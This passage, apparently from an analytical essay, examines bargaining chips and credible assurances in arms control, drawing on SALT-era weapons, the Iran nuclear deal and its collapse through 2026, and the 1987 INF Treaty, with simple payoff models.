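The United States gave up the full Safeguard system, which it probably could not have built. The American notes *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) state that Congress would not have approved it under any circumstances, and that even a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. SRMSC, a website on the history of Safeguard, adds that congressional and public opposition ended plans for a site to defend Washington.

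It is hard to tell how much Safeguard helped as a bargaining chip. The Soviets had their own reasons to want tight limits on missile defence, and they could see that Safeguard had weak support in Congress. But as part of the bargain they accepted a freeze on launchers while they were still building missiles and the United States was not. The trade seems to have slowed the Soviet build-up while the United States gave up little, though the freeze left the Soviets with more launchers.

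### The weapons that were not traded

The same negotiations did not limit a weapon that proved more dangerous. Missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carry several warheads and can send each to a different target. President Johnson authorised the American programme in 1965, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that Nixon had a unique chance to stop it in 1969. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once testing was finished, only inspectors could establish how many warheads a missile carried. Gerard Smith, head of the American arms control agency, proposed an immediate halt to multiple warheads and missile defences, but Nixon forbade him to offer this to the Soviets.

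The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon wanted multiple warheads because they were a cheap way to add firepower, and Nixon and Kissinger hoped they would restore American superiority. But many members of Congress wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the administration proposed a ban that it expected the Soviets to reject. It required on-site inspections and prohibited testing and deployment but not production, which suited the United States because it had already done much of its testing. The Soviets, who were behind, responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no on-site inspections.

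Potter (1977) notes that supporters defended multiple warheads at different times as an answer to Soviet missile defences, a way to cover more targets, a tool in the domestic fight over ABM and a bargaining chip. The ABM Treaty largely removed the first reason, but the programme continued. The 1972 agreements put no limit on warheads, and the American briefing notes list this freedom as an advantage. In 1974 the Soviets began to deploy multiple warheads of their own, on larger missiles, and then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. Pentagon officials came to fear that a couple of hundred such missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack, though the Air Force thought this danger greatly exaggerated. Washington never found out whether the Soviets would have accepted a genuine ban in 1969. They might have refused, since it would have preserved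 an American lead in the technology.

The cruise missile began more clearly as a bargaining chip. Laird proposed a long-range version for submarines in June 1972, within a month of the signing. According to *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980), this was partly because the Soviets had refused to discuss their own naval cruise missiles, and American officials thought they would keep refusing until the United States had something similar to trade. Neither Laird nor the Pentagon's research director had a convincing military reason for the weapon.

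Others soon supplied reasons to build cruise missiles. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger complained that James Schlesinger, by then the defense secretary, wanted the sea-launched version to hit Murmansk if the Soviets invaded northern Norway. An aide replied that existing submarine missiles could do that. Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes a 1977 argument by Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis that cruise missiles would force the Soviets to spend $10–15 billion on air defences, money they would otherwise put into offensive weapons. After President Carter cancelled a new bomber, the air-launched version became a central part of American plans, and NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles in Europe included a ground-launched one. Huisken writes that as enthusiasm grew, American negotiators had less and less freedom to accept limits.

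### When can a state give up a chip?

These weapons differed most clearly in how much support each had at home. Safeguard was expensive, its technology was doubtful, and Kissinger privately admitted to having "no military rationale" for the sites that were to protect missiles. Multiple warheads and cruise missiles were comparatively cheap, and the armed services wanted to use them. Such a weapon also raises its owner's no-deal payoff. In the numerical example, if a new weapon raised the sender's no-deal payoff from 25 to 40 and left the target's at 10, the sender would demand 65 instead of 57.5. If the sender's officials valued the weapon enough to put its no-deal payoff above 90, no agreement could satisfy both sides.

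The weapons also differed in how easily a rival could check a limit. Missile defences needed large radars and fixed sites, which were visible to satellites. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a tested missile carried, and a cruise missile's range and type of warhead could not be seen from outside. Both countries also had reason to fear a race in defences, whereas the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and Kissinger expected it to stay ahead.

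Three weapons from one country are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but they suggest that a government should trade a bargaining chip early, before it has finished testing the weapon and before its armed forces have made plans for it. At that stage, however, a rival may not be worried enough to make concessions for it. By Huisken's account, it became clear only in late 1974 or early 1975 that the cruise missile deeply concerned the Soviets. The Americans had still not decided what to use it for, but they came to value it more as the talks went on.

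## Will a rival believe that the pressure will stop?

A threat works only with an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. Thomas Schelling, who made this point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), thought some assurances were easier to believe than others. A state that tells a rival not to cross a line shows its restraint by doing nothing as long as the rival stays behind it. If it tells the rival to move back a mile, it has to promise not to demand another, and Schelling thought only a long record of keeping its word could show in advance that it would keep this promise. Pressure for an agreement on a technology usually requires this harder promise, because the rival has to change what it is doing.

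### The target's decision

Suppose a state demands that its rival give up a weapons programme that the rival values at 30. Punishment would cost the rival 100, and the rival sees a 90% chance of punishment if it refuses. Refusing is worth 30 − 90 = −60 on average. If the rival complies, it loses the programme and is still punished with probability *q*, so complying is worth −100*q* on average. It should comply only if *q* is below 60%.

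In general, if the programme is worth *v*, the punishment costs *c* and the chance of punishment after refusal is *p*, the rival should comply only if

*q* < *p* − *v*/*c*.

| Chance of punishment if the rival refuses | Chance if it complies | Value of refusing | Value of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −60 | −10 | Comply |
| 90% | 80% | −60 | −80 | Refuse |
| 50% | 10% | −20 | −10 | Comply |

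In this example, a near-certain threat fails when paired with a bad assurance, even though a doubtful threat with a good assurance succeeds. Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for a good assurance. If the chance of punishment is 90% when the rival refuses and 80% when it complies, the harm from punishment would have to exceed 300 before the rival complied. If punishment were equally likely either way, no amount would be enough.

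The rival needs stronger assurance if the programme also protects it. If it would suffer 150 instead of 100 from punishment after disarming, it should comply only if *q* is below 40%. A limit on a decisive technology could create this problem, since a state that accepts the limit may be less able to resist later demands.

### Power and a reputation for restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but weakens its assurance that the pressure will stop if the rival concedes. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so its rival expects it to carry out its threats. But the rival also expects further demands after the first concession, since the state would be just as strong as before. Extra power therefore helps coercion only if the threat gains more credibility than the assurance loses, and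 the theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

They think this helps explain why the United States often fails to coerce much weaker countries. Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002–03 if he thought Washington would remove him anyway. The Iraqi official Tariq Aziz had earlier complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack even if it complied. Libya agreed to dismantle its nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. American forces helped overthrow the Libyan regime in 2011, which may have made similar assurances harder for others to believe.

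A strong state can reduce a rival's doubts that the pressure will stop by earning a reputation for restraint, which requires keeping agreements it won under pressure and not asking compliant rivals for more. This reputation suggests that the state's aims are limited, and the state would risk losing it by breaking the next agreement. Cebul and colleagues cite the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and later used treaties to persuade other powers that Germany was satisfied. A state can have a reputation for both restraint and resolve if it consistently punishes rivals that refuse its demands and rewards those that concede.

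To test the theory, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025, when China demanded that Washington recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would take "active measures", which experts in the scenario interpreted as provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

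The experiment randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either the United States or China had military superiority in the region. They also read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and had since either kept to the agreement or pressed Vietnam for more. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States complied.

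| | Chinese military superiority | Chinese reputation for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the threat (0–4) | +0.45 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Credibility of the assurance (0–4) | −0.21 | +0.35 |
| Respondent's resolve to resist (0–3) | −0.20 | −0.25 |

These estimates adjust for respondents' characteristics. In a separate calculation, a reputation for restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. If the five-point scale runs evenly from 0 to 100%, Chinese superiority raised the perceived chance of punishment by about 11 percentage points after refusal and 5 points after compliance. Restraint towards Vietnam lowered the perceived chance after compliance by about 9 points. One episode of restraint towards a third country therefore strengthened China's demand about as much as military superiority did.

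The experiment supports the theory's account of how power affects threats and assurances. But Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to concede overall, so the experiment does not show that strength makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues point out that the median respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more believable. The survey did not test threats that are already nearly certain to be carried out, as many American threats are. In those cases, more power might mostly make the assurance less believable. The respondents were also members of the public deciding whether to give up islands that another country administered. Officials deciding on their own country's security might react more strongly.

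### Why pressure is hard to lift

A government may sincerely intend to lift sanctions and still be unable to promise it, partly because other groups want the restrictions to stay. These include domestic firms that gain from the absence of foreign competitors, its own officials who built their careers on enforcing the restrictions, and allied governments that fear the rival. When a leader offers relief, these groups can accuse the leader of weakness.

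Laws can outlast the dispute that produced them. In the 1970s the US Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union because the Soviet government prevented Jews and others from emigrating. Russia later let people leave, and presidents suspended the law's main effect from the early 1990s, but Congress did not repeal it for Russia until 2012. The act that repealed it also imposed new sanctions on Russian officials for human rights abuses.

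Governments also add demands to existing pressure. The United States has penalised Iran since 1979 for many reasons, and Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, notes that many of the sanctions target human rights violations and support for terrorism. A nuclear agreement gives Washington no obvious reason to lift these, although an Iranian bank or oil company may lose just as much business whatever the official reason. If the rival in the example above had to give up 70 instead of 30 to satisfy a larger set of demands, the highest acceptable *q* would fall from 60% to 20%.

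A new leader may also reject a predecessor's bargain. Cebul and colleagues cite research that links reputations more closely to leaders when those leaders have great influence over the policy, though some reputations survive changes of government. A president known for restraint may therefore be unable to pass all of that reputation on to a successor, and rivals will consider who might win the next election.

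### Ways to make the promise more believable

A state can give relief in stages. If the rival divides a programme worth 30 into six equal steps and receives relief after each, it risks losing only 5 if the relief stops. But some concessions are difficult to divide or reverse. A government can restore sanctions in a day, while its rival may need years to rebuild a dismantled plant.

Temporary relief may also be worth little. Suppose a foreign company needs five years to recover an investment, and there is a 20% chance each year that sanctions will return. The chance that they stay off for all five years is only 33%, so the company may not invest even though sanctions have been lifted. Making sanctions easy to restore protects the state that lifts them if its rival cheats, but it also gives the rival less reason to believe that they will stay off.

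Escrow, in which a third party holds money or goods until both sides perform, works well for a single exchange. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. When Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money on the agreed terms. Each government needs to trust only the holder, but the holder may depend on one of the parties. In 2023 about $6 billion of Iranian money went to restricted accounts in Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar agreed to stop Iran from using it. Escrow also works poorly for a promise of restraint with no end date.

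Other governments can guarantee an agreement, or the UN Security Council can endorse it. This makes breaking the agreement more diplomatically damaging but does not give the guarantors the power to compensate the victim. When the state that breaks its word also controls access to the world's main currency, foreign banks may obey that state whatever their own governments prefer.

Legislation binds a later leader more firmly than an executive order, since the leader would have to persuade the legislature to reverse it. But a president who lacks the votes cannot offer legislation, and a later Congress can pass new sanctions. A government using chip export controls as leverage in AI talks would face the same limits on what it could promise.

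### Iran and the 2015 agreement

Iran's nuclear programme is the longest recent case of pressure, agreement and renewed pressure. From 2006 the UN Security Council sanctioned Iran for enriching uranium, which can be used as fuel for power stations or, when enriched to about 90%, in a bomb. In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil and the United States threatened banks that paid for it, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved. Meanwhile, the number of centrifuges Iran had installed to enrich uranium rose from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

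Pressure had failed to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but it gave Iran a strong reason to bargain. In June 2013, voters elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to seek relief from sanctions. The United States had also changed its position. In secret talks in Oman that March, American officials had indicated that they might accept some enrichment in Iran. Because the pressure and this concession coincided, nobody can say how much each contributed.

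Iran and six powers reached an interim deal in November 2013 and a full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted extensive inspection. Most nuclear-related sanctions ended in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed the first steps. The Security Council endorsed the deal, and a "snapback" clause let participants restore UN sanctions quickly if Iran cheated.

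The agreement had several of the protections described above, but no American law required sanctions to stay off. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the agreement, though they were too small to block it, and President Obama used executive powers to suspend the sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew anyway and restored the sanctions under a policy that officials called "maximum pressure". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then set out twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment, limits on missiles and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria.

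Iran's oil exports fell from more than two million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. Iran kept to the enrichment limits for about a year while European governments tried and failed to preserve its trade. It then began to exceed the limits.

| Period | Highest level to which Iran was known to be enriching |
|---|---|
| 2010–13 | About 20% |
| 2014–15, under the interim deal | 5% |
| January 2016 to June 2019 | 3.67% |
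| From July 2019 | About 4.5% |
| From January 2021 | 20% |
| April 2021 to June 2025 | 60% |
| Since June 2025 | Unknown |

By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). If Iran enriched it further, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's usual measure.

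### What pressure did and what withdrawal did

The sanctions before 2015 and those after 2018 both hurt Iran's economy, but after 2018 Iran had less reason to expect that yielding would bring relief. In the model, breaking an agreement raises *q*. If Iran's estimate of *q* doubled from 30% to 60% while the pressure stayed the same, with *p* at 90% and the punishment at 100, the largest demand it would accept would fall by half, from 60 to 30.

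Later talks partly fit this account. When the Biden administration tried to restore the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave it. American negotiators said that Biden could not bind his successors. But Iran had also elected a more hardline president, and the two sides disagreed over an inquiry by nuclear inspectors and the US designation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization. Distrust of American promises was one of several obstacles, and a government that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its distrust.

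Defenders of maximum pressure dispute that the 2015 agreement was worth keeping. Its main limits on enrichment would have expired after 10 to 15 years, it did not cover armed groups that Iran supported abroad, and sanctions relief gave Iran money to fund them. They also say the United States abandoned the pressure too soon. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% and then 60% only after Trump lost the 2020 election, and its oil exports recovered under Biden as enforcement weakened. On this view, Iran was waiting for a softer president, and steadier pressure would have brought a better agreement.

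The timing counts against the idea that Trump's withdrawal alone caused Iran's jump to 60% enrichment. Iran's parliament had ordered 20% enrichment in December 2020 after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran went to 60% days after sabotage at its main enrichment plant. But Iran first broke the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, when the pressure was near its height, and more than two years of that pressure produced no new agreement. The United States also made very broad demands soon after breaking its own promise, so the policy's failure is weak evidence about what the same sanctions could have achieved with a narrow demand and a believable offer of relief.

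### War and the 2026 memorandum

Trump restored maximum pressure on Iran in February 2025 and opened talks that April through Oman (The Iran Primer, *Timeline US Iran nuclear talks*). On 13 June, two days before a planned sixth round, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States later joined the attack. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began. By November 2026, they still did not know exactly where the plant was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

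The pattern recurred the next year. AP's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reported on 24 February that the two governments would meet in Geneva that Thursday, while the United States assembled its largest force of aircraft in the region in decades. On 28 February Israel and the United States attacked Iran. According to House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), they said they aimed to bring about regime change as well as to hit the nuclear and missile programmes. A government cannot satisfy a demand for its own removal by giving up centrifuges, so this aim weakened any assurance that meeting the nuclear demands would end the pressure.

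The talks may have failed for a simpler reason. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that the American envoy Steve Witkoff lacked technical expertise and mischaracterised Iran's positions, which probably helped convince Trump that Iran was not serious.

After a ceasefire in April, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. Global Sanctions' *Memorandum of understanding between US and Iran includes sanctions relief* (2026) lists its main terms. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil shipping route it had largely closed during the war, and would never produce nuclear weapons. The United States would end all its sanctions on Iran. The two sides had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, which the Security Council would endorse.

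Supporters of pressure can point out that Iran signed after two military campaigns. But Iran had promised not to build weapons before, and CGTN (2026) describes that promise as the basis of the 2015 agreement. The United States, meanwhile, offered to lift far more sanctions than it had in 2015. Iran may have demanded more because it trusted American promises less, or because closing the strait had given it leverage.

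Washington planned to give relief in stages. Before the signing, an American official quoted in IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) said Iran would be rewarded for complying, not for signing. On 22 June the United States suspended its oil sanctions for 60 days, after Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would readmit inspectors. On 7 July, 15 days into the suspension, projectiles hit three tankers in the strait, and the United States revoked the oil licence within hours, as AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026) reported. Washington blamed Iran and resumed air strikes. Staged relief limited what the United States lost when the arrangement broke down, but it also showed buyers of Iranian oil how quickly relief could end.

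The negotiating period ended on 17 August without an agreement, and a week later the US Treasury withdrew further exemptions from sanctions. Some contact continued, and an American official told The Jerusalem Post that indirect talks had been constructive and that relief was possible if Iran made progress on nuclear issues (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*). But in the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Although the strikes had wrecked Iran's known working enrichment plants, outsiders had lost track of the uranium.

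In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran did not trust the United States. He added in an interview, reported in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), that Washington could earn that trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking steps to build confidence before technical talks.

Iran now also has to convince others that its own pressure will stop. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) said that traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day. Araghchi's offer to reopen the strait is worth most to Washington if shipowners also believe that Iran will not close it again in the next dispute.

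## Did pressure bring about the 1987 missile treaty?

Pressure on Iran has not produced a lasting agreement, but many people believe that pressure on the Soviet Union did. On 8 December 1987 President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016). A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) credits the treaty to Reagan's steadfastness and to an offer he made in 1981. But the Soviet Union rejected that offer, walked out of the talks in 1983, and changed its position only over the next four years.

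### The dual-track decision and the walkout

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could deliver three warheads anywhere in western Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite the party official Vitaly Kataev, who said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made this decision without expert advice, while the missile factories pushed hard for it.

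NATO's foreign and defence ministers responded on 12 December 1979 with what became known as the dual-track decision. According to a paper from the Italian institute IAI (1989), they agreed to modernise their intermediate-range missiles and offered to negotiate over them at the same time. They planned to install 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles from 1983. The threat came with an assurance that an agreement could reduce the deployment or make it unnecessary.

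In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. The Soviets would have had to destroy existing weapons to prevent a future deployment, and some of the American officials who drafted the offer expected them to refuse. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have left each side with some missiles, but both governments rejected it. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany on 23 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation left the talks the same day.

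### The war scare of 1983

Relations had already become dangerous that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alert was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

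In November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers were already under orders to look for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in eastern Europe on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level.

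Historians disagree about how close this came to war. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never expected an imminent attack. Petrov's false alarm is less open to dispute, though his superiors might also have recognised the error if he had passed the warning on.

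Reagan wrote in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody should tell them the United States had no such intention. On 16 January 1984 he gave a noticeably milder speech, stressing the two peoples' common interest in avoiding war and calling for dialogue. He also said that rebuilding American strength had put the country in a better position to negotiate. Some officials had been planning a more conciliatory policy since before Able Archer, and Reagan faced an election that year, so the war scare was probably only one reason for the change.

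The two governments agreed in November 1984 to begin new talks on space weapons, strategic weapons and intermediate-range missiles. Konstantin Chernenko still led the Soviet Union, and its negotiating positions had hardly changed since the walkout.

### From Reykjavik to the treaty

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed that all nuclear powers abolish their weapons in three stages by the end of the century. The Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had drafted the plan. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional army. Gorbachev and Reagan both took the plan more seriously than its drafters did. Reagan wrote that the United States would be "hard put to explain" a refusal. But most of his allies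 and much of his government opposed abolition, and his reply dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev agreed to leave British and French nuclear weapons out of the count and to remove Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the two men discussed giving up nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev offered all this as a package, on condition that the United States confine research on its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory. SDI was Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, including defences based in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. His directive on the summit, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, called the Soviet insistence on a single package "a major step backward".

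Gorbachev gave up the package four months later. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum, summarised in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Yakovlev argued that Reagan was politically weak and surrounded by opponents of arms control, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce any agreement before Reagan left office. He said little about SDI or the military balance. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, met the next day. Notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* show Gorbachev complaining of "American insolence" and the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko suggesting they take the SS-20s out of the package, which he admitted would be a step backwards. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

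In April Gorbachev made a more controversial concession to George Shultz, the American secretary of state. He agreed to include the Oka in the treaty, although the Soviets had tested the new missile only to 400 kilometres, well below the treaty's lower range limit. Marshal Akhromeyev opposed this, so Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, settled the matter before Akhromeyev joined the meeting. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a young West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

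In July the Soviets formally agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles in Asia as well. They also accepted intrusive inspections and offered to go further than the Americans were ready to go. The final cuts were very unequal.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

### Did the American missiles force Soviet concessions?

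The treaty closely resembled the zero option. In an interview with Lifflander (2012), in *Q&A*, Gorbachev regretted the deployment of the SS-20s because it had led the United States to install Pershings five minutes' flight from Moscow, which he compared to a gun held to the Soviet Union's head. The missiles also gave the United States something to trade. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the American weapons it feared most, although many officers objected to including the shorter-range missiles.

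The timing fits the pressure explanation less well. If the deployment had been enough to force concessions, they should have come in 1983 or soon afterwards, but the Soviets left the talks and prepared for a long confrontation. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired. The Pershings help explain why the Soviets wanted a treaty that removed them, but not why Gorbachev accepted terms that his predecessors had refused, or why he added the Oka.

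### Did missile defence do it?

Another popular explanation is that SDI, often called Star Wars, convinced Soviet leaders that they could not afford a new arms race. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tests this against official documents and notes kept by Kataev.

The Soviet arms industry initially used SDI to ask for more money, and SDI helped it win support for a matching programme rather than forcing concessions. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, which included many older projects. It approved them although a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

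Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat SDI, the planned American missile defence. The resulting plans included missiles that would finish their powered flight sooner, better decoys and attacks on satellites. Most relied on proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles, so progress came when they feared SDI less. Arms control also began to restrain Soviet space weapons. In February 1987 officials cancelled experiments on the Skif-DM spacecraft, which might have looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

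The plans cannot fully explain Gorbachev's decision in February 1987, because the Defence Council did not receive them until July. But Savranskaya and Blanton report that Velikhov and other scientists had already persuaded Gorbachev's circle that SDI was unlikely to work, and that Gorbachev had told the Politburo in March 1986 to stop being afraid of it.

SDI may still have had some influence, a view that the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* attributes to Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist. At Reykjavik the Soviets offered deep cuts in return for limits on SDI, which suggests it could have been a valuable bargaining chip. But Reagan refused to trade it, and the Soviets withdrew their offer. The INF Treaty became possible once they stopped demanding limits on SDI.

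### Economic decline and new thinking

Gorbachev had an economic reason to seek calmer relations, since he could not easily reform the Soviet economy while competing in an arms race. But the economy had been in trouble for years before he took office. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) notes Matthew Evangelista's view that economic pressure was not strong enough to force the later unilateral cuts. The INF Treaty was not an obvious way to save money either, since the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 nearly new Oka missiles at considerable expense. A leader worried about the budget could have chosen cheaper concessions.

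Soviet thinking had changed too, and some of the change began in the army. Soviet war plans called for troops to advance across Europe at 150 kilometres a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50 kilometres a day, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine required official plans to end in victory, so these findings had little effect on stated policy until Gorbachev was willing to act on them.

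Gorbachev also learned from foreigners. In March 1987 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told him that western Europeans feared the Soviet Union because of the size of its forces and the memory of its invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He repeated her point in several Politburo discussions. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, describes a consensus among Western and Russian scholars that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end, but warns that studying only those policies is too narrow. It does not explain, for example, why he believed the rest of the world would let him carry them out safely.

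### Did the Americans reassure Gorbachev?

American reassurance could have supplied that belief. Kieninger describes Shultz's arms control diplomacy as a continuous effort to build confidence. At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev discovered that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton think Geneva and Reykjavik helped reduce Gorbachev's fear that the United States would use SDI to support a first strike. *Power, interests and trust* (1999) makes a broader case for trust by comparing Soviet relations with West Germany, where trust developed, and Japan, where it did not. It argues that changes in power and interests alone cannot explain the difference.

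Soviet records show plenty of mistrust. After meeting Shultz in April 1987, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and that Shultz had come to extract concessions. In October he complained to Shultz that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him. He had some grounds for the complaint, because American positions on strategic weapons had hardened since Reykjavik.

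Gorbachev could think the Americans were grasping negotiators and still believe they would not attack. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had written in January 1986 that Gorbachev was taking a risk that was not really a risk, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Giving up 1,846 missiles required trust that the Americans would not attack, and the Soviet Union would still have thousands of strategic warheads if that trust was misplaced. American reassurance probably strengthened the belief, but Chernyaev wrote this before the Reykjavik summit and only two months after Geneva, so the summits may not have created it.

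### Pressure first and reassurance later

Together, these explanations account for the treaty better than any one of them does. Pressure by itself led to a walkout in 1983 and a larger Soviet weapons programme in 1985, but reassurance alone does not explain why the treaty eliminated these particular missiles, or why Soviet generals accepted the loss of the SS-20. The generals had something to gain from a deal because of the Pershings, and the summits made it easier for Gorbachev to offer one.

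Much still depended on Gorbachev. Reagan softened his tone fourteen months before Gorbachev took power, which helped restart the talks but did not change what the Soviets were willing to sign. An older Soviet leader might have gone on refusing. Gorbachev might have given up some SS-20s even if the United States had not deployed the Pershings, since he later cut his army without asking for anything in return. American reassurance consisted mostly of words and meetings, and the United States continued to install missiles, test nuclear weapons and fund SDI until the treaty was ready.

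The treaty also cannot show that the pressure was worth the risk. If the confrontation of the early 1980s had carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, it would still have ended peacefully 98 times out of 100, and the policy would have looked successful each time. In the earlier example of a state that used pressure to get better terms, an annual risk of disaster of about 1.1% was enough to cancel the gain.

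The Pershings arrived too late to have caused Petrov's false alarm or the Able Archer alert, but they could have made a later false alarm more dangerous. Soviet officers would have had perhaps half an hour to check a report of missiles launched from the United States, but only minutes if they believed that Pershings were on their way to Moscow. American specialists doubted that the missiles had the range and accuracy for such an attack, but could not convince the Soviets. The Soviet belief that Pershings could strike Moscow made the missiles so valuable in negotiations, but it might also have led to a disastrous mistake.

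### Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals

The treaty also affected what the Americans thought of Gorbachev. Kydd reads his foreign policy as a series of costly signals, with the INF Treaty as the first important one. Larger steps followed, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts of 1988 and the decision to let eastern Europe go its own way in 1989.

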